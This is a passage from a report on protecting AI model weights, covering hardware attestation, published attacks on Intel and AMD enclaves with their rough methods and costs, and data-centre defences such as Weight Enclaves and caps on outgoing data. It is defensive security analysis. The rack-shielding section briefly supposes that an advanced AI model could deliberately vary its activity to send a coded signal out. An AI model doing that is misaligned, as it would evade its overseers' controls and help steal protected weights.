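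| Whoever writes the approved list | Which software counts as good | They add an altered program, which then gets the key |

AMD keeps its root key in special hardware and uses it only to sign the keys for each processor family. The verifier has to keep its own copy of the matching public key. If it downloads the key each time, an attacker on the network could substitute a fake one, which would make the attacker's forged certificates appear genuine.

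In Bartock and colleagues' example, Intel made the processor, certified it and ran the service that checked its report. One of the three authors works for Intel. Relying on one company is convenient, but it leaves a customer who worries about a mistake or a spy at Intel without an independent check. Customers can run the verifier themselves, but they must then get all the checks right.

The key server's administrators matter just as much, because they may be able to change its policy or hand over the key without attestation. The example's setup file contains the key broker's administrator password, and the draft recommends deleting the file after setup.

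The approved list comes from several sources. The values for the GPU come mainly from NVIDIA. The verifier that Schambach and colleagues describe reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, then downloads NVIDIA's approved values for those versions. For the virtual machine, the customer has to calculate the expected value in advance, which works only if building the software twice produces exactly the same files. Even a date written into one file during the build will change the result.

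The list also needs upkeep, since every software update changes the value. Somebody has to add each new version promptly, or the service won't start, and remove old versions, because a malicious host can start any version still on the list, including one with a known flaw.

Approving a signing key instead of individual values saves a lot of work. The verifier then accepts any virtual machine whose expected value was signed with that key. But whoever holds the key can approve a malicious program, which is a reason to divide that power among several people.

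### What a report leaves out

A report shows which program the machine loaded, not that the program is harmless. It also describes only the moment of launch. If an attacker takes over the program through a bug an hour later, a new report will contain the same launch measurement.

AMD's measurement normally covers the virtual machine's firmware, the core of its operating system and its startup settings. It doesn't cover files the machine later reads from disk or downloads. The owner can close part of this gap by building a hash of the disk's contents into the measured software, which then rejects any data that doesn't match. Intel's TDX also has registers for measuring software loaded after launch, while AMD's SEV-SNP has nothing comparable (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, *Proof of Cloud*, 2025).

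The model's weights also load later, so an ordinary report doesn't show which model is running. Ruiloba Portilla notes that an AI company could quietly replace a model with a cheaper one, and customers would have no reliable way to notice. They also have no proof that the model they are using is the one that passed the company's safety tests.

### Attesting a model or a dataset

PAL\*M extends attestation to models, datasets and what a company does with them. When someone asks to test a model, for example, a measured program inside the enclave hashes the model, the test questions and the score. The processor signs these hashes together with the usual measurement of the program. An outsider can then confirm that this model got this score on this test without seeing the weights. These signed reports can also form a chain, with one linking a model to the data used to adapt it and another linking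 an answer to that model.

Large datasets make this harder. They often stay on a disk that the host controls, so a malicious host could change a record after the program has hashed the dataset but before it uses that record. Training programs also tend to read records in random order, so an ordinary running hash would differ each time.

In Chantasantitam and colleagues' design, the program hashes each record as it reads it. It then turns the hashes into large numbers and multiplies them, using a rule that keeps the product at a fixed length. The order of multiplication does not affect the result, just as 2 × 3 × 5 and 5 × 2 × 3 both give 30. Each hash also covers the record's position in the dataset, so the host cannot secretly swap two records.

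They built PAL\*M on a server with TDX and an H100, and give its cost as under 11% for common operations. That figure doesn't hold for every job. In one test, the program calculated statistics for a large collection of books:

| Where the dataset was | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded into the enclave's memory | 339.09 minutes | 339.16 minutes |
| Left on the disk | 331.73 minutes | 576.97 minutes |

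With the dataset on disk, the job took 74% longer. Chantasantitam and colleagues report this as 42.5% because they express the extra time as a share of the new total. Producing the signed reports took about a second, and nearly all the delay came from hashing individual records. The delay would matter less in training, where the GPU's calculations take most of the time.

PAL\*M can show that a developer used a particular dataset, but somebody trustworthy still has to say what is in it. A high score on a safety test is also weak evidence of safety if the test is poor. The design assumes that nobody attacks the hardware physically, for example by swapping the GPU.

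### Where the chip is

An ordinary report does not show where the machine is. Someone could buy genuine servers, put them in their own building, pass every check described above, and then take their time attacking the hardware. According to Rezabek and colleagues, these enclaves are not meant to stop such attacks, and researchers have carried them out for under $1,000.

AMD's reports can include a number that identifies the chip. To use that number to work out where the chip is, a customer would need a reliable list of which chips are in which building. Cloud companies can also choose a kind of signing key whose certificate leaves the number out.

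Proof of Cloud uses a second security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which many servers already have. The TPM stores boot measurements and signs them with its own key. The cloud company certifies the TPMs in its data centres, so a TPM's signature shows that the TPM belongs to that company.

The difficulty is showing that the TPM and the processor are in the same server. An attacker could run the virtual machine on their own hardware and forward any questions for the TPM to a real cloud server. Both sets of answers would be genuine. Rezabek and colleagues call this a mix-and-match attack, and their main defence is for customers who rent a whole server:

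1. When the server starts, an Intel feature measures the hypervisor and a program that acts as a virtual TPM for the virtual machines. The physical TPM stores the results.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only if those results match the approved ones. The physical TPM signs a statement vouching for this key.
3. The virtual machine puts a hash of the key's public half into its own report from the processor.
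4. The verifier checks the cloud company's certificate and both reports, including whether the processor and the virtual TPM recorded the same startup.

Rezabek and colleagues argue that the wrong key or a different startup record would expose forwarded answers. They give a formal proof, which assumes an attacker who controls all the host's software but cannot touch the hardware. They built a working version on Google's cloud with TDX. The guarantee is weaker for those who rent only a virtual machine, because the cloud company runs the virtual TPM and customers have to trust it to do so honestly.

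The design also assumes that the cloud company will not physically attack its own servers. Rezabek and colleagues think this is reasonable, because the company would lose more from the damage to its reputation than it could gain. That is a good argument about the company, but a technician bribed by a foreign state has different incentives. For other buildings, they suggest that a trusted authority could certify servers in tamper-evident cases. Either way, a customer can learn whose data centre the server is in, but not who has physical access to it.

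## How enclaves have been broken

Researchers have repeatedly broken the enclaves on Intel's and AMD's server processors. Some attached a device to the server's memory, some tampered with a memory module, and others used only a cloud administrator's control over the host's software. The attacks below threaten AI models even though none reads a GPU's memory directly, because the processor handles the weights before the GPU does, and users rely on the processor's attestation report as evidence that the GPU can be trusted.

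### Encryption that repeats itself

Many of these attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. The encrypted result depends on the key, the data and the address where the data goes:

encrypted block = E(key, address, data)

The encryption key stays the same for as long as the virtual machine runs, so writing the same data to the same address always produces the same encrypted value. Suppose a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, where "yes" is encrypted as 7F3A and "no" as C219. Someone who can see the memory can tell when the answer changes, even without the key. Once they find out what 7F3A stands for, they can read all the later answers. A program that signs messages handles its secret signing key in small pieces, each with few possible values, so an observer can sometimes reconstruct the whole key from the repeats.

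This encryption also lacks an integrity check to detect changes to the encrypted data and a freshness check to detect an old copy being put back. SEV-SNP's Reverse Map Table stops the hypervisor from doing either, but it only controls which addresses software may use, so it can't detect memory chips returning the wrong data.

Intel's earlier enclaves, called Software Guard Extensions (SGX), protect part of a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. On PCs, they had stronger memory encryption, which produced new ciphertext with every write and detected when old data had been put back. *SecScale* (2024) reports that Intel struggled to extend this design beyond 256 megabytes of protected memory. *Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit at 512 megabytes and says Intel gave up the stronger guarantees on servers to reach 1 terabyte. An AI service that loads large weights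 through the processor's memory needs the larger size. *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for better encryption hardware, since Intel dropped the PC version partly because it was slow.

SGX still matters for AI because Intel uses small SGX enclaves to vouch for TDX's attestation reports.

### Tampered memory modules

A memory module is a removable board of memory chips, with a small extra chip that stores the module's capacity for the processor to read at startup. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke et al., 2025) showed that this stored value can be falsified with about $10 of equipment. The researchers set it to twice the real capacity. The extra addresses then pointed to memory that already had an address, so software could reach the same data through two addresses. SEV-SNP guarded only one of them, and the researchers used the other to interfere with protected memory and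 defeat attestation.

Kaspersky's *BadRAM* points out that an attacker needs to handle the module only once and can do the rest remotely. Some modules can be altered without physical access, according to Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024), because manufacturers leave the small chip unlocked to support features such as coloured lights for gamers, and an administrator can then change it through software. A module could also arrive from a supplier already tampered with.

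AMD fixed this with a firmware update for its third- and fourth-generation EPYC server processors, which now check for duplicate addresses at startup. Asad and colleagues explain that the attestation report shows whether the processor completed this check, so a key server can refuse machines that did not complete it. Intel's TDX seems to have already had a similar check.

### Devices on the memory bus

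Researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed an attack called Battering RAM that targets the memory bus, the wires between the processor and its memory modules. They put an interposer, a small circuit board that cost them less than 50 euros, between a module and the processor. The interposer behaves normally at startup, so it passes AMD's new check. Later, it redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025).

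On Intel servers, Battering RAM let the researchers freely read and change SGX memory, which gave them access to the keys used for attestation. On AMD servers, it bypassed attestation on an up-to-date SEV-SNP machine, according to the conference abstract reproduced by cysecstream (2026). The interposer works with DDR4, an older type of memory. The researchers told SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can fix the flaw, and they have published everything needed to build the device.

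WireTap, an attack developed at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only reads memory traffic. The team slowed the traffic on an Intel server with DDR4 memory so that second-hand equipment could record it, then used repetition in the encrypted data to work out what SGX was doing. They had the machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

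Many of the same people then built TEE.fail, which does this on newer servers with DDR5 memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They tested SGX and TDX on a fifth-generation Intel Xeon, and SEV-SNP on AMD Zen 5 hardware.

Researchers extracted the key used to authenticate attestation reports from an Intel machine that was fully updated and that Intel's checks rated as trusted. Using forged reports and a GPU report from a different computer, they got two programs, one of them a chat service for a language model, through NVIDIA's attestation even though neither ran in an enclave.

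The AMD machine was using ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from seeing encrypted memory but does not stop an attacker from monitoring the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues still extracted signing keys from a widely used encryption library running inside a confidential virtual machine.

Better protection for the attestation keys would not have stopped every attack. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network that keeps a single master key in its members' enclaves. They got the master key by reading one member's own secret from memory traffic, without attacking the attestation system. The key that decrypts a model's weights is a similar target, since it is short and the virtual machine has to use it.

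TEE.fail has practical limits. The researchers' equipment could watch only one memory channel, and Intel requires at least 16 for TDX on these servers. They also had to control the host's operating system to make the right data pass through that channel at the right time, so a technician with only an interposer could not carry out the attack alone.

### Attacks through the host's software

A cloud administrator can try other attacks remotely. Many use side channels, which are traces a calculation leaves in things like timing, power use or processor parts that programs share.

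CounterSEVeillance recovered secrets from SEV-SNP virtual machines by reading the processor's performance counters. TDXDown bypassed a TDX feature meant to stop the hypervisor from running a virtual machine one instruction at a time, and recovered signing keys. Stefan Gast, one of the CounterSEVeillance researchers, told SecurityWeek that attacks from an untrusted hypervisor are "exactly what technologies like AMD SEV or Intel TDX are trying to prevent".

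Side channels can expose AI models as well as keys. HyperTheft extracted model weights in 2024 by watching encrypted memory, according to a timeline of enclave attacks on the blog Unmitigated Risk. This is less of a threat to a large model on a confidential GPU, because the host can't watch the GPU's memory in this way, but prompts still pass through the CPU. TDXRay, published in 2026 by researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google, tracked which parts of memory a TDX virtual machine was using.

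According to Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), programmers can prevent this by writing programs whose use of memory doesn't depend on secret data. Encryption software is normally written this way, but software that prepares text for a language model is probably written for speed, and an AI company would have to check all of it.

Other attacks use interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause its work and run a special routine. A virtual machine needs some interrupts from the hypervisor to work. The Heckler and WeSee attacks sent malicious interrupts that made the virtual machine's operating system compromise itself. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, recommend dividing the virtual machine into levels of privilege, so that a small trusted part can screen what the hypervisor sends.

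Attackers can also break enclaves through firmware. Fabricked, an attack on AMD's Zen 5 processors, uses the motherboard's startup firmware, which the cloud company controls. The firmware is supposed to lock the settings that route memory traffic inside the processor, but a malicious version leaves them unlocked. Tom's Hardware reports that the host could then read protected memory and forge attestation reports. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists only a possible loss of integrity and rates the flaw's severity 5.9 out of 10. If the researchers' claims are right, that rating is too low for anyone who relies on attestation. AMD has released or planned patches.

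AMD has patched several other software flaws in SEV-SNP, raising the firmware's version number each time. A customer can then refuse any machine whose attestation report shows an old version. This works only if nobody can forge the version number.

### The stolen root seed

Shen and Qin forged it on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors, called Milan. The root seed is the secret in the chip's fuses behind its signing keys. The chip hashes it again and again to get a value for each firmware version, from the highest possible version down:

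value for version n − 1 = H(value for version n)

Older firmware receives a value that has been hashed more times, so its key doesn't reveal the keys of newer versions. Someone who has the root seed can calculate every value in the chain, including those for versions AMD hasn't released yet.

The attack has two parts, and its complete program is public. MilanLaunchy runs the attacker's code on the secure processor by using outdated firmware with a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. BadFuse can then extract the seed because AMD protected the fuses against reading but not properly against writing. Shen and Qin carried out the attack entirely through software on an EPYC 7413. They installed the old firmware through the baseboard management controller, a small chip that the Gladstone researchers singled out as a weak point in AI data centres.

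AMD replied in April 2026 that an internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack depends on a known flaw. That is a poor answer, since AMD's remedy for the 2021 flaw was to let customers reject old firmware by its version number, and the stolen seed makes the version number useless. The first flaw is in read-only code inside the chip, and Shen and Qin's proposed defences for the fuses involve hardware changes, so existing Milan processors will probably stay vulnerable.

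They demonstrated the attack only on Milan. AMD certifies each family of processors separately, so a key server can refuse Milan chips altogether.

### The attacks compared

| Attack | Access and equipment | Tested on | What it gave the attacker | GPU attestation | Vendor's response and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | One-time access to a memory module; about $10 | SEV-SNP; TDX seemed to resist | Access to protected memory, defeated attestation | No effect shown | AMD fixed it in firmware |
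| Battering RAM | Memory bus and host software; about $50 | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Intel attestation keys, defeated AMD attestation | No effect shown | Out of scope; no patch possible |
| WireTap | Memory bus and host software; up to $1,000 | SGX with DDR4 | Intel attestation key | No effect shown | Out of scope; no patch |
| TEE.fail | Memory bus and host software; under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Intel attestation key, other keys from an AMD virtual machine | Passed without an enclave | Out of scope; no patch |
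| CounterSEVeillance | Host software | SEV-SNP | Secret keys | No effect shown | AMD said SEV doesn't protect the counters; Zen 5 adds protection |
| TDXRay | Host software | TDX | Patterns of memory use | No effect shown | Intel leaves the fix to customers' software |
| Heckler and WeSee | Host software | SEV-SNP; Heckler also TDX | Interference with the virtual machine's operating system | No effect shown | Partial fix inside the virtual machine |
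| Fabricked | Host firmware | SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Access to protected memory, forged reports | No effect shown | AMD has released or planned patches |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse | Host firmware | SEV-SNP on Milan | Root seed, forged reports for any version | No effect shown | AMD plans no action; probably unfixable on existing chips |

The Milan attack was not demonstrated on GPUs, but an attacker could still combine its forged reports with a borrowed GPU report, as in TEE.fail.

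### What one stolen key can do

An attestation key is far more useful to an attacker than the machine it came from. A report forged with a stolen key has a valid signature and certificate so, as Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) explains, the key server cannot distinguish it from a genuine one.

The attacker therefore doesn't need to open the server that runs the model. They could buy a similar one, extract its key at home and give that key to a cloud administrator, who could use it to forge reports and obtain the key that decrypts the weights. This works if the key server accepts any genuine Intel processor.

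The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key's certificate, but only after someone notices the theft. KU Leuven warns that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

Chuang and colleagues recommend a stricter rule, under which the key server accepts only individual processors that the customer knows are in a secure place. Intel similarly suggests that server owners show which certificates belong to their machines. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse machines in this way across different makes of processor. A server bought by an attacker would then be useless to them, because its key wouldn't be on the list of accepted machines. Such a list would be awkward to keep for blockchain networks that let anyone join, but should be much easier for an AI company that knows which servers it rents.

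The list doesn't help if the attacker can reach a processor on it. A cloud administrator could do that remotely with Milan, but TEE.fail requires someone to open a server inside the data centre.

### Why vendors exclude physical attacks

Intel and AMD both responded to WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail by saying much the same thing, that their server enclaves were never meant to stop someone who tampers with the running hardware. Intel did not register the first two as vulnerabilities and said that its memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the newer servers. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), which covers Battering RAM, and its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both say that AMD plans no mitigations.

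AMD and Intel stated this exclusion before the attacks, AMD in its 2020 technical paper on SEV-SNP and Intel in its 2021 description of server SGX. Asad and colleagues argue that the new attacks confirm the exclusion was right. An enclave still protects against a much more common danger, somebody who breaks into the host over the network.

Chuang and colleagues object that many customers use enclaves because they don't want to trust whoever runs the machine. The security writer Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, also considers physical access to be exactly what enclaves should protect against. Marketing has encouraged this expectation. NVIDIA, for example, promised protection from people with physical access. The vendors are right about what they documented, but a customer who read only the advertisements would have expected protection that the product didn't provide.

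The exclusion of physical attacks also has exceptions. AMD patched BadRAM, and in December 2025 it released fixes for another physical attack, on the firmware of its secure processor. It did so even though it stated in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* that the attack was out of scope. AMD seems to fix physical attacks when a firmware update is enough and to decline when the fix would require a new chip. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

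Intel offers an optional integrity check on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, which it says gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The check would not stop TEE.fail from reading the traffic, because TEE.fail works without changing any data.

Some attacks that need no physical access are also out of scope. AMD's *TDXRay* puts all of that attack's side channels out of scope, although SEV-SNP was built to resist a hostile hypervisor.

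### When technicians handle the servers every day

Excluding physical attacks makes most sense if physical access is rare, and in a large data centre it isn't. Technicians open servers to replace failed parts, including memory modules, which is where an interposer is fitted. Researchers at KU Leuven list maintenance staff as one way an attacker could gain physical access.

According to Asad and colleagues, SEV-SNP treats a technician who handles a switched-off server as untrusted, but assumes that whoever hosts the running server will not attack it. These rules fit a technician's work awkwardly. A technician normally switches a server off to change its memory. If they add an interposer and switch the server back on, the design treats them as untrusted during the installation but assumes that nobody is attacking when the interposer does its damage.

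The equipment costs no more than the $1,000 budget that RAND assumes for its weakest class of attacker. The attacks take more skill than that class has, but a state could supply the skill and a prepared device, so the technician would have little to do except install it. Schneier describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. A state might also break into the host over the network, which would give it the software control it needs without a second accomplice.

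Defenders reply that all these attacks require getting a device into a particular server, which good physical security can prevent. Locked racks keep out most people in the building. Staff can inspect servers on delivery and after repairs for an interposer, which would be visible between a memory module and its slot. Location checks such as Proof of Cloud, together with a list of approved processors, stop an attacker from substituting a server they keep at home. Rezabek and colleagues rely on the data centre for this protection, and their argument is strong for attacks by outsiders.

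The reply works against insiders only if the people with keys to the racks are honest or somebody reliable is watching them, because a lock doesn't stop a technician whose job is to open it. An inspection can also come too late, because an attacker who has extracted an attestation key can remove the interposer and keep using the key. Someone would have to watch the repair, or the server would need tamper protection that records every opening. The watcher has to know what an interposer looks like and must not be working with the technician.

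The same assumption extends to people who never open a server. Whoever keeps the list of approved processors could add one that belongs to an attacker. They also have to remove a processor from the list before it leaves the building for repair or resale, because whoever receives it could take their time extracting the key.

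## Hardware protections outside the enclave

A technician who can open the server rack can help defeat an enclave by attaching a device to the server. High-security data centres therefore need other hardware that reacts to tampering, keeps cryptographic keys out of reach and limits how much data can leave.

### Keys and tamper protection

A hardware security module is a small, hardened computer that creates and stores keys and doesn't release them in readable form. Other machines send it data to decrypt or new programs to sign, and it returns only the result. An intruder who takes over the key server therefore can't copy the master key and use it elsewhere. They can still use the key through the module, because it can't distinguish a stolen login from a legitimate one. Requiring two people to approve each request makes this harder, as long as the intruder can't change that requirement.

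These modules usually have tamper protection, which comes in two types. Tamper-evident seals and cases show marks if someone opens them. Tamper-responding cases use sensors to detect opening or drilling, and erase the keys at once. FIPS 140-3, the American standard for cryptographic hardware, requires evidence of tampering at Level 2 and a response to an opened cover at Level 3.

A seal is useful only if somebody inspects it and can recognise a replacement. A tamper-responding case works with nobody watching, but a fault or a saboteur can set it off. Erasing an accelerator's memory could interrupt a training run on thousands of chips, though it would not destroy the model, because the operator has an encrypted copy.

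Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection to cover every part of an accelerator that handles unencrypted data, including its cores and memory. They leave the choice of mechanism to each company. Protecting an accelerator this way is much harder than protecting a security module, which uses little power and can sit in a block of resin. A leading accelerator uses about 1,000 watts, needs constant cooling and sometimes has to be replaced. Protecting only the accelerator would leave the host's memory modules exposed to the memory-bus attacks that broke Intel's and AMD's enclaves.

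Better anti-tamper technology may already exist. Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the American government has kept some of its own from industry because it is sensitive. Nevo wants agencies to license or release it.

### Accelerators that run only signed code

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that handle the most valuable models to reject all unsigned code, so that an intruder who controls the host can't run a program that copies out the weights. The rule covers the firmware, which the manufacturer signs, and the small programs that each carry out one step of the model's calculations. On NVIDIA's Blackwell, code verification depends on the host processor's enclave, so an attacker who breaks the enclave may be able to bypass the check.

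Signing each program separately still allows what the draft calls a composition attack. Suppose one approved program copies numbers from one part of the accelerator's memory to another, and a second sends finished answers to the host. Both are necessary, and each is harmless on its own, but a compromised host could use the first to copy the weights to where answers normally go, then run the second to send the weights to the host.

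Thiergart and colleagues suggest two defences. The accelerator could check that programs run in an approved order, as Huawei's Ascend-CC design does. Alternatively, programmers could merge many small steps into a few large programs and verify that no combination of them can leak data. Merging requires no help from the chip's manufacturer, but it complicates the software.

The rule also slows research. Engineers may not write code and immediately run it next to the weights, because all code must first be tested and signed. As with attestation, bugs and misused signing keys remain a risk.

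### Weight Enclaves

The SL5 design keeps the models that need the most protection in Weight Enclaves, which are isolated parts of a larger network that has no connection to the internet. Any work that needs direct access to the weights, such as training, running or studying the model, happens inside a Weight Enclave. Other machines on the network can send requests to the enclave and receive answers. Research experiments that an AI model writes and runs itself take place outside the enclave, in confined environments with few privileges.

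This stops someone who breaks into an ordinary research machine from copying the weights across the network, but it doesn't stop an attack hidden in incoming data. Training data or a prompt from outside could be designed to corrupt the model, so Thiergart and colleagues require the company to hold all such data in a physically separate area until it passes screening. They concede that no existing screening method works against sophisticated attackers.

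The design is mainly for a company that uses its best model internally, and it rules out serving that model to the public over the internet. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a related design for running finished models at SL5. It uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. A common type has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a detector at the other, so no software can send anything back. A diode that carries answers out could also carry weights out unless something limits how much data can pass through it.

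### A physical cap on outgoing data

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to limit how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. An intruder with full control of the software then couldn't raise the limit. The time a thief needs is easy to calculate:

time = size of the file in bits ÷ bits per second

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Sending it out at 10 megabits a second takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days. The draft doesn't set a rate, so the rates in this table are only examples.

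| What the thief sends | Size | At 10 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's weights | 1 terabyte | 9.3 days | 93 days |
| The same weights, compressed to a quarter | 250 gigabytes | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| A smaller model | 100 gigabytes | 22 hours | 9.3 days |
| The smaller model, compressed to a quarter | 25 gigabytes | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days |
| Notes on a training method | 1 megabyte | 0.8 seconds | 8 seconds |
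| An encryption key | 32 bytes | 0.00003 seconds | 0.0003 seconds |

A thief can compress weights by rounding them. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the file to a quarter of its size, and the model usually still works, though slightly worse. Rounding shrinks the file less if the company already stores its weights in a compact format.

Even 93 days may not be enough. IAPS notes that Chinese state hackers have stayed undetected in critical American networks for months or even years. Stretching the theft of 1 terabyte to two years would require a cap of about 0.13 megabits a second, or about 0.03 megabits a second if the thief can compress the weights to a quarter of their size.

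Such a low cap would also restrict legitimate work. At roughly four bytes of text per token, 0.03 megabits a second carries about 1,000 tokens a second, which might be enough for a few dozen AI agents but not for thousands. Thiergart and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the Weight Enclave and sending out only its conclusions. The protected model could also write just the plan of an experiment and leave the detailed work to a weaker model outside. The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the company needs. Otherwise, the draft says, the company needs other controls.

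A cap on the main network is also useless if data can leave by another route. IAPS warns that thieves could use the separate networks through which administrators manage servers. If two Weight Enclaves hold the same model, an intruder in both could copy half the weights from each and finish in half the time.

The cap doesn't apply to data carried out on a disk. The SL5 design requires staff to carry encrypted disks between sites when a transfer is too large for the cap, so disks would regularly leave the building. A stolen disk is useless without the key, but an insider who can write unencrypted weights to a disk can bypass the cap.

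Anthropic already uses a version of this measure. In May 2025 it announced "preliminary" limits on data leaving the systems that hold its weights, but did not give a rate. It expects the limits eventually to be low enough to make it very hard for an intruder to remove the weights before anyone notices. In its fuller report, Anthropic calls the measure experimental and says that having to work out what data normally leaves its systems has already made attacks easier to detect. It also says it may one day have to move the weights to a network with no outside connection.

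Anthropic's limits are meant to give its security staff time to react, whereas the SL5 cap has to work even if nobody notices the theft. Like the rest of Anthropic's weight security at the time, the limits were designed to stop non-state attackers, but not insiders who can get access to systems that process the weights. SL5 is meant to stop both states and such insiders.

### Training across several sites

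A cap on outgoing data makes it very difficult to train one model across several data centres. The sites normally exchange model updates constantly, and one update can be about as large as the model. Sending a 1-terabyte update at 10 megabits a second would take over nine days.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the American standards agency NIST, describes how Microsoft connects distant data centres with its own optical fibres so that they can train together almost in real time. Thiergart and colleagues would rule this out for Weight Enclaves by forbidding direct network connections between them. They admit that this might make training across sites impossible. They mention a speculative alternative, training in which couriers exchange disks once a day, and ask for better ideas.

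The less sensitive parts of the SL5 network may still connect over long distances, but each connection needs at least two network encryptors in series. These devices sit at the edge of each site and encrypt all outgoing traffic and decrypt incoming traffic, so someone who taps the cable between sites sees only encrypted data.

The two encryptors have to come from different manufacturers, following what the US National Security Agency (NSA) calls the "Rule of Two". If an attacker had an independent one in ten chance of knowing a way through each encryptor, the chance of getting through both would be one in a hundred. The benefit shrinks if both manufacturers use the same chip or encryption library, because a single flaw could then affect both encryptors.

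Encryptors don't help against an intruder inside one of the sites, because they would encrypt stolen data like any other traffic and deliver it to the other site. An encryptor should block all traffic when it fails. A failure therefore cuts the connection, and Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to provide spares safely. Both encryptors must meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3. The government and its contractors can get stronger, NSA-certified models.

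The task force still isn't sure that two good encryptors are enough to protect a long-distance link from a state. For nearby buildings, it wants all traffic from Weight Enclaves to run through hardened pipes with alarms, even if the traffic is encrypted.

### Shielded racks

Electronic circuits give off faint radio waves that vary with the data they process. Someone with a sensitive antenna can sometimes use these waves to work out an encryption key. IAPS suspects that current AI hardware is poorly defended against this, and notes that outsiders can't easily check because the designs are secret. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an advanced AI model could deliberately vary its activity to send a coded signal.

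The draft proposes metal racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels (dB) between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, a range that extends beyond ordinary Wi-Fi frequencies. Every 10 dB cuts a signal's power to a tenth, so 100 dB leaves one ten-billionth. In open space, this is like moving the antenna 100,000 times as far away. The figure comes from an NSA specification for shielded enclosures, and the draft leaves open whether AI racks need that much shielding.

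An AI rack needs openings for power cables, cooling pipes and a door. Each opening can leak radio waves unless it has a filter or a tight metal seal, and seals wear out as technicians open the door for repairs. Power cables can also carry traces of the computation out of the building, so the SL5 facility needs equipment that smooths its power supply. The Foundation for American Innovation found that data centre standards rarely require enough protection against such emissions unless the site handles classified information.

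### Checking hardware on delivery

All these protections depend on the hardware being genuine when it arrives. Attackers can tamper with accelerators, network equipment, cables or cooling systems in the factory or on the way. Guo and Tomlinson think the rush to build AI data centres has made tampering easier, because a few suppliers are producing large volumes under poor security. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that buyers have little power to demand better security, because they have few alternatives.

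Thiergart and colleagues want companies to X-ray important components, analyse their materials and run electrical tests before using them, and to repeat the inspections later. They also ask for a sample of accelerators to be tested before the company accepts a delivery. Testers would check that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation reports are valid and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

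Testing a sample works well for finding a fault that affects the whole delivery, but it will probably miss a few doctored chips. Suppose an attacker has altered 5 accelerators out of 10,000. If the company tests 100, it has only about a 5% chance of picking any of the 5. For a 90% chance, it would have to test about 3,700. A doctored chip could also behave normally during the test.

Inspection works best against counterfeits and added parts. It is much less likely to find a back door inside a chip with billions of transistors. Thiergart and colleagues therefore also want manufacturers to guard against tampering during design and production. The American government has a Trusted Foundry programme for making sensitive chips, but private companies can use it only for government contracts.

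### Management controllers

The baseboard management controller in each server could undermine several of these measures. According to Guo and Tomlinson, it can change the server's startup settings, install firmware and control how the server starts. It runs independently of the operating system, so security software running on that system may not notice an attack. Malicious firmware can also survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks.

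NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that its security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in controller firmware used in data centres and wrote working attacks for nine. They warn that one compromised controller can give an attacker lasting, hidden access to an entire fleet of machines.

In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation published a comparison of common security standards with the needs of a data centre that trains leading AI models. The comparison calls the management system a "blast radius multiplier", because an attack on one part can spread through the whole cluster. In an ordinary company, a compromised server might expose one department's files, but thousands of servers in a training cluster work on the same model.

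General standards handle this badly because they were mostly written for facilities where the important traffic passes between the company and the outside world, and a firewall can inspect it. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between accelerators. Inspecting it may be impossible at those speeds, and the accelerators' networks have no suitable place to do it. Management controllers are also easy to overlook, because administrators reach them through a separate network. The foundation recommends extending the standards, though it doesn't consider them wrong.

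The SL5 Standard is such an extension, but it doesn't fully close this gap. It specifies startup checks for accelerators in detail and leaves other components to existing frameworks. Anthropic's security certifications include SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two of the standards that the foundation examined. They are evidence of good general practice, but weak evidence that a training cluster's management system is safe.

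The foundation recommends treating the management network as "Tier-0", the category for systems that control everything else. Operators should keep it separate from other networks, restrict and monitor access to it, and vet the companies that supply its firmware.

A newer specification from the European standards body ETSI may help. It bans remote logins to the most powerful accounts and requires support for startup checks and protection of models while they are being processed, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. But Guo and Tomlinson wrote in July 2026 that AI data centres still lacked established security standards.

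### What companies can buy now

A company that wants SL5 protection can order some of the equipment today, but has to persuade chip manufacturers to develop the rest.

| Protection | Available now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
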